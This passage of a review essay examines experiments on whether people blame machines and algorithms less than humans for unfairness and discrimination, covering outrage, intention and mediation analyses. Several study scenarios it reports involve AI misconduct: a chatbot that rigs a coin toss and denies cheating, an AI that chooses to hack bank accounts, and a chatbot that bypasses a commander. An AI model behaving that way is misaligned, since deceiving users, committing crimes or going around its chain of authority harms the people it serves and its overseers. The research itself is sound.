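The difference is clearest for violations of authority. In one scenario, someone walks away while their boss questions their work, and in the machine version a robot does this to its user. About 39% of those who read the machine versions of the authority scenarios saw nothing morally wrong, compared with 18% for the human versions. Maninger and Shank also cite a 2019 experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a human more than an automated drone for canceling an approved military strike, because they saw the human as defying a chain of command.

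Fairness fits the prediction, but care and loyalty don't. People judged harm by humans more wrong than harm by machines, although harm is supposed to be agent-neutral, and they judged betrayal about equally wrong for both. The distinction may also be too simple for fairness itself. A biased referee is unfair partly because referees have a duty to be impartial, so participants who condemned the robot may have accepted that a machine can take on that role and its duty.

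Maninger and Shank found no significant difference in blame between humans and machines that caused harm after adjusting for the other ratings, and the link between wrongness and blame was similar for both. They take this as support for the view that harm is the most basic moral violation, which is central to Gray's dyadic morality. But the adjusted difference was not significant for authority, sanctity or liberty either, and the study may have missed real differences.

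### How far the results extend

The experiment used only a few scenarios per foundation, and each had its own details. A participant who was lenient towards the phone assistant may have thought it was only serving its owner, an excuse that wouldn't apply to a robot referee. With four unfair acts, it's hard to tell how much of a result is due to unfairness and how much to these particular stories.

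Another weakness is that the 1,591 ratings came from only 281 participants. Someone who blames machines harshly in one scenario will tend to do so in the next, so six ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of six people. Tests that treat the ratings as independent make results look more certain than they are. The blame gap is large enough to remain after correcting for this, but some smaller effects may disappear.

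Mechanical Turk workers also aren't a representative sample of the public, and the studies predate ChatGPT. Maninger and Shank note that people then met few artificial agents in daily life, and acknowledge that machines with very limited capacities are not ideal for scenarios about intentional wrongdoing. Participants may have rated the machines' ability so low because they pictured a simple device. Someone who now uses AI agents to plan and carry out whole tasks might rate it higher, which should also raise blame according to the path model.

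### Robots in person and AI in the news

Other experiments have mostly confirmed that people recognize wrongdoing by machines, but their results differ on whether people judge it to be as wrong as the same act by a human. Maninger and Shank cite a 2020 study by Jaime Banks in which participants judged a human or a robot that answered moral dilemmas aloud. Each dilemma concerned a single moral foundation, which the answer either upheld or violated. Participants judged the answers to be about equally good or bad whether a human or a robot gave them.

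In one exception, 92 people who met either a human or a robot in person judged the robot's unfair answer more severely than the human's. The robot's answer averaged 2.1 on a seven-point scale from bad to good, compared with 4.4 for the human's. The main study, in which 402 Americans watched videos, found no such difference. The in-person groups were small, and the researcher could not assign people to them at random because the robot was too big to keep moving. The participants also judged what the human or robot said they would do, and they rated responsibility, which is more ambiguous than blame.

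Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, started with wrongs by AI systems that people had personally encountered, rather than invented ones, and wrote nearly identical versions with human wrongdoers. Participants judged the humans' behavior more wrong and more intentional, and blamed the humans more. The results for intention and blame agree with Maninger and Shank's, and the difference in wrongness resembles what they found across all moral foundations. It therefore doesn't show that people consider unfairness by a machine less wrong.

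In a second study, Wilson and colleagues showed some participants both versions of a scenario, so that someone rating the AI also saw a human doing the same thing. Seeing both made no significant difference. If people treated humans more harshly only because they hadn't noticed the parallel, it should have narrowed the gap. In their written explanations, participants often described the AI as programmed and so unable to intend what it did. They tended to see the humans either as fully responsible or as having made an honest mistake. People can therefore excuse a human for an accidental wrong too, but they first have to decide that it was an accident, whereas many assume this of a machine.

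*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven incidents from the news, including one in which an AI judge of a beauty contest picked mostly light-skinned winners. The researchers varied whether a violation occurred and whether participants learned about the algorithm. When there was a violation, only 43.5% of participants said they were sure of it. Learning about the algorithm made participants more likely to report a violation.

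This uncertainty matters for discrimination, which may be visible only in a pattern of results. Maninger and Shank told participants outright that the referee made bad calls to help one team, but readers of a news story about a beauty contest had to decide whether the outcome was biased or a coincidence. An experiment that states the violation plainly will miss cases in which nobody is blamed because nobody is sure anything wrong happened.

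Shank and DeSanti also found that a violation led participants to judge the AI as more wrong, but not its programmers, its users or the organization behind it. Participants attributed moderate awareness and intention to the AI, and those who saw more of a mind in it judged its violation as more intentional and more wrong. People thus still blame machines, though less than they blame humans. *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* (Shank, DeSanti and Maninger, 2019) likewise found that people faulted AIs less than humans for the same violation when the two made a decision together.

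### When a chatbot rigs the game

By 2025, people could judge machine wrongdoing from their own experience with chatbots. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people and showed them mock conversations in which a chatbot violated a moral norm. In the fairness scenario, the chatbot offers a coin toss. If the user wins, they get another answer, and if they lose, they must donate to a charity for AI welfare. The chatbot wins three times in a row and denies cheating.

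Twenty of the 28 called this bad behavior, and six had mixed feelings. Thirteen described it as trickery, manipulation or cheating, although a fair coin would produce three straight wins one time in eight. They may have been reacting more to the user being unable to see the coin than to the odds. Others objected to gambling itself or to the chatbot's rudeness, and some faulted the programmers or thought the user foolish for playing.

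Responses to the other foundations partly match Maninger and Shank's findings. In the loyalty scenario, a chatbot reveals that it has been using a person's conversations to improve itself and increase profits. Only six participants called this bad, and none described it as disloyal; they talked about consent and privacy instead. But 20 condemned a chatbot that bypassed a commander and went to senior officers, whereas many of Maninger and Shank's participants saw nothing wrong with a machine defying authority. Bypassing a military commander is much more serious than turning up the television while someone is talking, so the difference may be due to the stakes rather than changing attitudes.

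The interviews show that people readily see a chatbot as a cheat, but they included no human wrongdoer for comparison, so they can't show whether people would blame a person more for the same trick. Conservatives were also underrepresented. Wilson and colleagues found that people blame humans more than AI agents, though Banks cites them in passing as evidence that people generally blame AI agents more.

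### Why some studies find more blame for machines

Reviews of the literature describe the evidence as mixed. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* lists several studies in which people blamed artificial agents as much as humans or more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes conflicting findings about cars. In one study, when a human and an automated driver shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. In another, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

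In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found no difference in how much participants blamed humans and machines in scenarios about driving, medicine and military decisions. Breaking a norm increased blame equally for both. The researchers conclude that people hold machines to human standards when they see the machines as autonomous. Maninger and Shank's participants mostly saw machines with little ability to change the outcome, so the two results may be compatible.

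Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested the role of autonomy. In their scenarios, a person uses an AI system and the AI hacks into bank accounts to get money. The scenarios varied in who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the method. About 160 participants from Britain and the United States rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

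| Who made the choices | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Whether people blame the human or the machine more can therefore depend on a single detail of the story. When the AI had chosen the crime, whether it had also chosen the goal did not affect blame.

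The human and the machine in these ratings did different things. When the AI chose the method, the user had only asked it to make money, which isn't a crime, so the AI understandably received more blame. Studies that divide blame for one event between people and machines measure the effect of their roles as well as the effect of being a human or a machine. Maninger and Shank avoided this by giving each participant only one kind of wrongdoer to judge.

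Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Across the two versions, participants assigned more causal responsibility and blame to a human than to an AI that made the same decision or took the same action. This suggests that the gap Maninger and Shank found still exists for AI agents that can carry out a complicated crime.

However, the crime was theft, which involves harm as much as fairness because the victims lose something. If people judge unfairness the same way, they would blame a hiring algorithm that excludes an ethnic group more if it devised the selection criteria itself than if it applied the company's. Even then, they would blame it less than a manager who devised the same criteria.

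## Why does a biased algorithm cause less outrage than a biased manager?

When an algorithm discriminates against women, people tend to be less outraged than when a manager does. Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit and argue that it arises because people are more ready to suspect a manager than a program of being motivated by a dislike of women. Their eight studies are good evidence that the deficit exists, at least in scenarios about hiring. The evidence for their explanation is weaker, and Bigman also co-authored research in which people attributed more sexism to algorithms than to humans.

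### The eight studies

The main scenario is based on a real program that Amazon developed to screen résumés. The program marked down applicants who mentioned women's colleges or used phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it.

In the invented version, an audit finds that a software company called AeonTech hires almost no women, although many apply. Either a self-learning algorithm or a human resources specialist first rates each application from one to five stars, and only the best-rated applications reach the hiring committee. The screener systematically gives women fewer stars than men. Some later studies changed the story, as described below.

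| Study | Participants analyzed | Main measure | Algorithm | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Motive | 230 of 240 Americans | Prejudiced motive (0–100) | 54.0 | 72.4 | d = 0.69 |
| 2. Outrage | 770 of 804 Americans | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 | d = 0.42 |
| 3. Company | 458 of 482 Americans | Rise in outrage at the company (points out of 100) | 40.9 | 48.7 | η² = 0.014 |
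| 4. Credit | 211 of 241 Americans | Approval of a company with high gender equality (0–100) | 41.9 | 50.8 | η² = 0.085 |
| 5. Technology workers | 155 of 206 workers in Norway | Outrage (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 | d = 0.34 |
| 6. Programmers | 783 of 964 people in the US and Canada | Outrage (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 | d = 0.28 |
| 7. Human-likeness | 737 of 801 Americans | Outrage (0–100) | 51.8 if human-like, 52.1 if tool-like | No human condition | Not significant |
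| 8. Liability | 225 of 240 men in the US and Canada | Company's legal liability (0–100) | 49.1 | 66.6 | d = 0.61 |

Here d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and η² (partial eta squared) is the share of variation that the difference explains after excluding variation explained by the other effects in the analysis.

The motive study asked participants how much they agreed that the screener was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women and did not want to hire them for skilled jobs. The algorithm averaged 54, so people attributed some prejudice to it. They considered it more objective than the specialist (51 versus 25) and thought it had discriminated less (80 versus 89), although the story described the same pattern of ratings in both cases.

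The outrage study measured anger, outrage and disgust at the discriminatory actions rather than at the manager or algorithm, because participants might not see an algorithm as a sensible target for anger. The difference was not significant among the first 240 participants (p = 0.098), so the researchers recruited more. They registered this extension in advance, and the result remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. But adding participants after a nearly significant result makes a false positive more likely, and the researchers did the same in the programmer study.

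In five replications covering discrimination by gender, race and age, people were consistently less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased person, with effects from d = 0.26 to d = 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the difference among the general public may be fairly small.

The replications, the Norwegian study and the programmer study averaged ratings of outrage with ratings of how wrong, immoral or unjust the discrimination was. So they cannot show whether people thought the algorithm's discrimination was less wrong or were just less angry about it.

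### What happens to the company

In the company study, using an algorithm for hiring did not protect AeonTech from outrage. Participants rated their outrage at the company before and after learning about the discrimination. At first they were angrier if it used an algorithm than if it used a specialist (23.6 versus 11.4). Learning about the discrimination raised their outrage less if the company used an algorithm, but the final ratings, 64.5 with the algorithm and 60.2 with the specialist, did not differ significantly.

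In the credit study, each participant compared two companies, one that used an algorithm and one that used a specialist. When both companies discriminated, participants gave the one with the algorithm a slightly lower combined score for blame, deserved punishment and anger (54.4 versus 59.7). This is the closest that any of the eight studies comes to measuring blame, but participants were rating the company, not the algorithm or the specialist.

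When both companies ranked in the top 5% of their industry for gender equality, the one that used the algorithm received less praise. It also received more criticism (28.2 versus 20.2), which Bigman and colleagues had not expected. But in these stories, the screener achieved equality by systematically rating women more favorably than men. Some participants may have considered that unfair, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how much credit people give companies for reducing inequality.

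Men in the liability study judged whether AeonTech was liable under a law against intentional discrimination, and found it less liable when the algorithm had done the screening. But the liability questions were about discriminatory intent and intentional prejudice, and participants answered them soon after rating how prejudiced the screener was, so a close connection between the two sets of answers is not surprising.

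Participants in the Norwegian study were employees at five technology companies, and they imagined the discrimination happening at their own company. Those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger outrage deficit, and those who said they knew little showed none, so not understanding the technology does not seem to explain the deficit. The difference in outrage had no clear practical consequences. Participants were about equally likely to want the offender replaced, and to want the company to apologize, investigate and hire more women, whether the offender was a program or a man.

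### From mind to motive to outrage

Bigman and colleagues propose that people feel less outrage at a biased algorithm because they see less of a mind in it than in a person, and so are less likely to infer prejudice from its decisions. The first step in this explanation rests mainly on earlier research on mind perception, while their own studies concentrate on prejudice and outrage.

The proposal is about motive, not just intention, since a manager can reject women on purpose without disliking them.

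To test the chain, Bigman and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of the screener on outrage into a part that runs through perceived prejudice and a remainder. It uses two regression equations:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

X is 1 for the algorithm and −1 for the human, M is the rating of prejudice, and Y is the rating of outrage. The coefficient a measures how much the type of screener changes perceived prejudice. b measures how much outrage rises with each point of perceived prejudice when the type of screener stays the same, and c′ is the screener's remaining effect on outrage. The i terms are constants, and the e terms cover everything else that makes people's ratings differ. The screener's total effect on outrage is c′ + ab.

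In the outrage study, a was −7.65 and b was 0.85. Going from the human to the algorithm changes X by 2, which lowers perceived prejudice by about 15 points. At 0.85 points of outrage per point of prejudice, outrage should fall by about 13 points. The actual fall was 12.3 points. The remaining effect, c′, was close to zero, so participants who thought the algorithm was as prejudiced as the specialist were about as outraged by it.

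When the researchers added perceived intention to the analysis, motive accounted for about seven tenths of the indirect effect and intention for the rest.

This still does not prove that perceived prejudice causes outrage. The researchers randomly assigned the type of screener, so they know it changed both ratings. They did not assign how much prejudice each participant saw, so b is only a correlation. Some participants may have become angry first and then looked for prejudice to justify their anger, as Alicke's theory of blame would predict. Others may care so much about sexism that they rated both the prejudice and their outrage highly. Either would make b larger than the true effect of perceived prejudice on outrage.

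### Changing the motive directly

A stronger test changes how prejudiced the algorithm seems and then checks whether outrage changes too. Two of the eight studies did this.

In the programmer study, some participants learned that the algorithm came from a company that was hostile to women. Men had founded the company, made up 95% of its programmers and earned more than their female colleagues. Others learned that the algorithm came from a company founded by women, which paid men and women equally and employed equal numbers of each as programmers. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

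| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm with no information about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The algorithm from the sexist company caused as much outrage as the human specialist. People evidently do not rule out prejudice in an algorithm, and the outrage deficit can disappear if they have a reason to suspect it. In a separate survey, 183 people agreed about equally with three explanations for a biased algorithm: it copies past decisions, it reflects its programmers' beliefs, or it makes its own decisions. Without a settled view of where the bias comes from, people may rely heavily on what they learn about the algorithm's makers.

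Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may instead have been angry at the sexist company, and that this anger may have affected their view of everything it made. If so, the study shows that the programmers' reputation matters, but not that people were reacting to a motive they saw in the algorithm.

The human-likeness study avoided this problem by leaving out the programmers. Some participants read that the algorithm was like a person who forms tastes and chooses applicants it likes, while others read that it was a mathematical tool that extracts useful features from data. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8, but outrage stayed the same.

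This is awkward for the theory because each extra point of perceived prejudice in this study went with 0.68 more points of outrage, so a 13-point rise should have added about 9. Bigman and colleagues suggest that human-likeness also makes people more trusting and forgiving, which canceled out the increase. Other research has found such effects, so this is possible. But they infer the canceling effect from the same analysis, where the remainder has to be negative because the total effect is zero and the estimated path through prejudice is positive. If the correlation between prejudice and outrage exaggerates the causal effect, there may have been little or nothing to cancel.

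In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, Xu, Yu and Peng (2022) found clearer results by measuring participants' desire to punish. In one of their six experiments, this averaged 4.98 for a human who discriminated, 4.56 for an algorithm with free will and 3.94 for an algorithm without it. In another, it averaged 5.52 for a human and 4.43 for an ordinary algorithm, while a human-like algorithm averaged 4.97, closing about half of that gap.

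These experiments support the idea that seeing more of a mind in an algorithm makes people react more strongly to its discrimination. They are less informative about prejudice, because an agent can have free will without disliking anyone. They also measured people's desire to punish, which may depend on how human the algorithm seems in a way that outrage does not.

The difference could matter for hiring with language models. The program in Bigman and colleagues' main scenario only assigns star ratings, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation of why it rejected someone. If that makes the model seem more human, people may be more likely to suspect it of prejudice and want it punished. It is harder to predict whether they would also be more outraged.

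### When algorithms seem more sexist than people

Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found the opposite about motive in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster reporting four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who discriminated in the same way. In the abstract, the researchers note the contrast with earlier work but do not explain it.

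Participants may have pictured different programmers. In the earlier research, telling people about a sexist software company was enough to make an algorithm seem as prejudiced as a human. People who already associate the technology industry with sexism might assume something similar without being told.

People may also call an algorithm sexist because its decisions harm women, without believing that it dislikes them. The earlier motive scale included both ideas, so averaging its items could hide opposite answers. Analyzing the items separately would show whether people rate algorithms higher on being sexist but lower on disliking women.

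RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* describes an "algorithmic penalty" in a survey experiment where Americans judged algorithms more harshly than humans for otherwise identical decisions about employment and unemployment. This penalty is compatible with an outrage deficit for discrimination. In Bigman and colleagues' company study, participants disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, but the news of discrimination angered them less. Whether people appear harsher toward the human or the algorithm can therefore depend on whether a study measures their total reaction or only their reaction to the discrimination.

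Bigman and colleagues considered reasons why an algorithm might cause more outrage. It can reject thousands of applicants while a single manager rejects hundreds, and people tend to judge unfamiliar practices more severely. Their main scenario kept the scale of the harm the same for the algorithm and the manager. In real cases, the larger number of victims could offset people's weaker outrage at algorithms.

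### Other kinds of discrimination and other reactions

Xu and colleagues, a group of Chinese psychologists, found similar deficits in scenarios about discrimination by gender, education, ethnicity and age. Their first two experiments found small to moderate differences in the desire to punish (d = 0.27 and 0.38), though the first fell just short of significance.

*Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several reactions to discrimination by AI and by humans. The table shows how many points lower each average was for AI.

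| Type of discrimination | Moral cognition | Moral emotion | Moral behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.45 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Age | 0.44 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The gap was about twice as large for emotion and behavior as for cognition. If moral cognition is close to a judgment of wrongness, the gap was smaller in how wrong people thought the act was than in how they felt about it and what they wanted to do about it. That would fit Maninger and Shank's finding that people judge unfair acts about equally wrong whether a human or a machine commits them.

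Hu and colleagues also measured perceived experience and perceived efficacy, two aspects of mind perception. Both correlated with stronger moral responses, at 0.47 and 0.48. But they correlated with each other at 0.83, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

The best evidence on blame comes from *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 people. When an AI system gave an openly discriminatory reason for a decision, such as race or gender, participants blamed its developers and users more but did not blame the system more. How much they blamed the system depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could deserve blame. Those who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved. Evidence of discrimination could hardly change how much the others blamed the system, because they had ruled out blaming a machine.

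Bigman and colleagues worry that lower outrage could weaken collective action against discrimination. Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026), in *When AI is sexist*, tested this with 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States. Participants read an invented news report about AI systems discriminating against women, human experts or officials doing so, or an unrelated subject. In both countries, participants rated AI as less of a threat to women than human discriminators. In Türkiye, the average threat rating was 4.52 for AI and 5.56 for humans on a seven-point scale.

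Willingness to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence that the type of discriminator doesn't matter for collective action, because even the report about human discrimination did not increase willingness to act. Many participants may already have been willing. Akay and colleagues note that recent murders of women had received wide coverage in Türkiye, as had restrictions on reproductive rights in the United States.

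### When observers belong to the group that loses out

In most of these experiments, people judged discrimination against someone else, and the liability study excluded women by design. Members of the affected group may react differently. In Bigman and colleagues' large British replication, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, while the difference among women was smaller and just short of significance (p = 0.052). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test. Akay and colleagues found no significant evidence in either country that the gap in perceived threat depended on gender.

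*Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2021) reports seven studies on the belief that algorithms discriminate less than humans because algorithms are more accurate and less emotional. People who thought they might face discrimination were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them, but this preference disappeared when they learned that algorithms train on past human judgments.

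That result seems to conflict with the Norwegian study, in which people who knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm. But general knowledge of AI differs from being told, just before making a judgment, that algorithms can inherit human bias. Someone who knows how AI works may also see the bias as a technical fault that engineers can fix.

Across six experiments with 2,794 people, Choi and Chao (2024) found in *For Me or Against Me* that people who received an unfavorable decision thought AI was fairer than a human and reacted less negatively to it. In one experiment, students imagined being an intern in a workplace dispute that either a manager or an AI system resolved. Participants saw AI as unemotional, which apparently made them less likely to suspect a personal bias. Reminding them that AI can be biased reduced the difference.

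These decisions were unfavorable but not discriminatory. A person who loses a dispute may accept the outcome because they think the other side had a better case, but someone who knows that an employer rejects everyone from their ethnic group has no such reason to accept it.

In *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2024) asked 442 White Americans and 162 people of color to think of a friend of another race and imagine that they both used the same automated systems. In nine scenarios, a system treated one of them worse, for example by offering a loan at a higher interest rate or failing to recognize their voice. People of color considered the systems less fair and trusted them less when they were treated worse than when their friend was. White participants showed the opposite pattern.

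Self-interest alone cannot explain this, because it would make both groups more critical when they lost out. White participants were harsher when the disadvantage fell on a friend of color, so both groups may have been drawing on what they knew about racial discrimination. A person of color who gets a worse loan offer may recognize a familiar pattern, while a White person may attribute the same offer to chance. But Kim and colleagues did not include a human decision-maker. To find out whether the outrage deficit extends to victims, researchers would need to give people evidence of discrimination against their own group and randomly vary whether a manager or an algorithm was responsible.

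## Are humans judged by intentions and machines by outcomes?

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This rule could explain why a biased algorithm causes less outrage than a biased manager, and why people often judge a machine more harshly than a human for causing an accident. The rule roughly fits the book's experiments but exaggerates the contrast, because people also consider intentions when they judge machines and give outcomes a lot of weight when they judge humans.

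Hidalgo and colleagues recruited 5,904 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to read about either humans or machines. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version of a scenario. They rated how morally wrong, harmful and intentional the act was, and answered questions such as whether they liked the actor or would hire it for a similar job. None of the standard questions was about blame.

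### Twenty-four scenarios about bias

The bias scenarios cover hiring, university admissions, pay and policing. In each, an organization brings in a new decision-maker, such as a manager, an algorithm or a squad of police robots, and an audit later examines its record. In half the scenarios, the newcomer treats Hispanic, African American or Asian people unfairly. The hiring manager or algorithm, for example, never selects candidates from the group, even when they are as qualified as the others. In the other half, the newcomer is fairer than the system it replaced. Four settings, two kinds of record and three ethnic groups make 24 scenarios, each with a human and a machine version.

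In all the unfair scenarios, participants saw the humans' actions as more intentional than the machines' and held the humans more responsible. They also tended to judge the humans' actions somewhat more wrong and, in several scenarios, more harmful, although the victims had lost the same thing. The differences were largest for university admissions, and slightly larger when the victims were African American or Hispanic than when they were Asian.

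Hidalgo and colleagues call these patterns "relatively weak". They asked roughly ten questions about each of the 24 scenarios, so a few differences would probably appear by chance. The results for particular ethnic groups therefore deserve less confidence than the difference in perceived intention, which appeared in every unfair scenario. Maninger and Shank also found a large gap in perceived intention.

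Participants wanted the company to replace a biased human with another person, but they preferred not to replace humans with machines. They were somewhat more willing to promote a human who corrected a bias than a machine that did the same. Otherwise, they rated humans and machines that made things fairer similarly, except in policing, where they judged human officers much more favorably than robots.

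### Accidents and gambles

Participants were harsher on machines when an accident caused physical harm. In one scenario, a driver or a driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian. Participants judged the driverless car's action less moral, more harmful and even slightly more intentional than the driver's, although the tree fell by chance in both cases. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see such an accident as bad luck when a human is driving but as an error when a machine is.

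Another scenario separates the decision from its outcome. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half of them for certain and trying to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Both options save 5,000 people on average. When the gamble failed, participants judged the algorithm's decision less moral and more harmful than the politician's, although they thought both had acted equally intentionally. They seem to have given the politician credit for trying to save everyone, while the algorithm may have looked defective. When the decision-maker took the safe option, the moral ratings hardly differed.

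When the gamble succeeded, participants still judged the politician more favorably than the algorithm. This fits poorly with the idea that people judge machines by outcomes, because if they did, an algorithm that saved the whole town should have received at least as much approval.

### A formula for wrongness

To find a general pattern, Hidalgo and colleagues combined more than 27,000 responses and fitted the same equation separately to judgments of humans and machines. Leaving out the constant, it is

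W = B₁·H + B₂·I + B₃·H·I

H is perceived harm and I is perceived intention, both on a scale from 0 to 1. W is wrongness, from 0 (extremely right) through 0.5 (neither right nor wrong) to 1 (extremely wrong). The last term allows harm and intention to reinforce each other, so a harmful act can seem especially wrong if it also seems deliberate.

| Coefficient | Machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (B₁) | 0.345 | 0.182 |
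| Intention (B₂) | −0.168 | −0.163 |
| Harm × intention (B₃) | 0.303 | 0.513 |

Raising intention from 0 to 1 changes wrongness by B₂ + B₃·H. For a very harmful act (H = 0.9), the change is about 0.30 for a human (−0.163 + 0.513 × 0.9) but only about 0.10 for a machine.

Similarly, raising harm from 0 to 1 changes wrongness by B₁ + B₃·I. For an act that seems almost entirely accidental (I = 0.1), the change is about 0.23 for a human and 0.38 for a machine. People therefore give more weight to intention when judging humans, and more weight to accidental harm when judging machines.

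The negative values of B₂ imply that intention makes an act seem less wrong when it does little harm. This makes sense because the scenarios include good deeds. A recruiter who makes admissions fairer on purpose deserves more credit than one who does so by accident.

According to the fitted equations, people judge humans more harshly than machines only when harm and intention are both very high. For most other combinations, they are harsher on machines.

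### Why unfairness counts against humans

People tend to judge humans more harshly than machines for unfair acts, because these acts seem both harmful and deliberate. Participants usually rated a human's act as either very intentional or hardly intentional, while their ratings for machines clustered in between. They could therefore excuse a driver who swerved to avoid a tree more fully than a driverless car that did the same. But a manager who never selects equally qualified candidates from one ethnic group is hard to excuse, because the audit has found a consistent pattern rather than a single mishap.

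For example, suppose an accident and an unfair decision both have a harm rating of 0.9. People rate the accident's intention at 0.1 whoever causes it, but they rate the unfair decision's intention at 0.8 for a human and 0.5 for a machine. With these invented ratings, and intention weighted at 0.30 for humans and 0.10 for machines, the unfair decision seems more wrong than the accident by 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21 for a human and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 for a machine. The difference is larger for the human because people see more intention in the act and also give that intention more weight.

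In this comparison of unfairness with physical harm, most of the bias scenarios look deliberate, while most of the physical harm scenarios are accidents. Either the kind of wrong or how deliberate it seems could therefore explain the results.

Some evidence suggests that deliberateness matters more. When a human cleaner used an old national flag to clean a bathroom floor, participants judged the act more wrong and more intentional than when a robot did the same, although nobody was treated unfairly. In Maninger and Shank's experiment, participants considered most of the human acts intentional and also judged harm by humans more wrong than harm by machines.

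Hidalgo and colleagues report that differences in perceived intention explain most of why people judge humans more harshly than machines for unfairness, but not why they judge machines more harshly for physical harm. Something else must contribute to the harsher judgments of machines. One possibility is that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing it make a mistake.

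The bias scenarios do not include an obvious accident, such as a recruiter who sorts a spreadsheet incorrectly and rejects every applicant from one ethnic group as a result. If people judge humans by intentions and machines by outcomes, they should be harsher on an algorithm than on a recruiter for this kind of accidental unfairness.

### How well the rule fits

In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo writes that intent is "irrelevant" when people judge machines, but his own model doesn't support this. Intention raises the wrongness of a very harmful act by a machine by about 0.10, and by 0.16 in a version that allows for some participants being harsher overall.

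The claim that people judge humans by their intentions also needs qualifying. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness for both humans and machines, while intention alone explained at most 2%. The figure for intention is partly misleading, because intention makes good deeds seem better and bad deeds worse, and these effects can cancel out. But even a model with both ratings and their interaction explained only 48% of the variation for humans and 43% for machines. When intention exceeds about 0.78, extra harm raises wrongness more for humans than for machines, so people do care about the outcome of a human's deliberate act.

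In the chapter on bias, Hidalgo and colleagues infer a nearly opposite rule, that people judge unfair acts by their outcomes. Participants saw much more intention in the humans' acts than in the machines', but judged them only slightly more wrong. Hidalgo and colleagues compare this with the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, under which discriminatory outcomes can break the law without any intent to discriminate. The two views are compatible if intention makes people judge humans more harshly for unfairness, but only slightly.

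A more serious problem is that people's ratings of harm and intention depend on who acted. The model compares humans and machines at the same ratings, but people often rate the same event differently for a human than for a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their use of these ratings to predict wrongness a "heroic assumption".

In the accident scenarios, the pedestrian suffers the same injury in both versions, but participants rated it more harmful when a driverless car caused it. The harm ratings evidently measure more than the outcome. Some people may have rated an act as harmful because they already disapproved of it, which would exaggerate the influence of harm on wrongness. Alicke's theory of blame suggests that people could also see an act as more intentional because they disapprove of it. A better test would vary the actor, the intention and the outcome independently,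 as Cushman varied belief, desire and outcome in his experiments with humans.

The model also predicts judgments of wrongness, which can differ from blame. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 195 undergraduates a story about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless a railway worker or an AI program diverted it onto a track where it would kill one. Ratings of wrongness did not differ significantly between the human and the AI, but participants blamed the AI more (43.97 versus 31.63 out of 100), whether or not it diverted the trolley. In a second experiment, the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge. Participants' judgments depended on whether the agent pushed the person, not on whether it was a human or an AI.

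The trolley result shows that people can blame a machine more than a human even when they consider the behavior about equally wrong. The small difference in wrongness in the bias scenarios therefore doesn't reliably predict how much more people would blame the manager than the algorithm.

### Giving a machine more agency

People may judge machines differently because they see less of a mind in them. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this by describing a character called Alice as a human to some participants and as a machine to others. The machine had either high or low agency (the ability to plan and act) and either high or low experience (the ability to feel).

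The researchers recruited 719 British people and analyzed the answers of 625. After reading about Alice, participants judged her actions in nine scenarios, most of them from the earlier book. Two scenarios concerned discrimination. In one, Alice gives female employees lower raises than equally good colleagues, and in the other, she is biased against minority applicants to a university.

Participants' judgments of humans and machines mostly differed in the same direction as in the book, but by less. The table shows how much wrongness rises when intention or harm goes from 0 to 1 while the other stays at its study median (0.2 for intention, 0.4 for harm).

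| Who Alice was | Effect of intention | Effect of harm |
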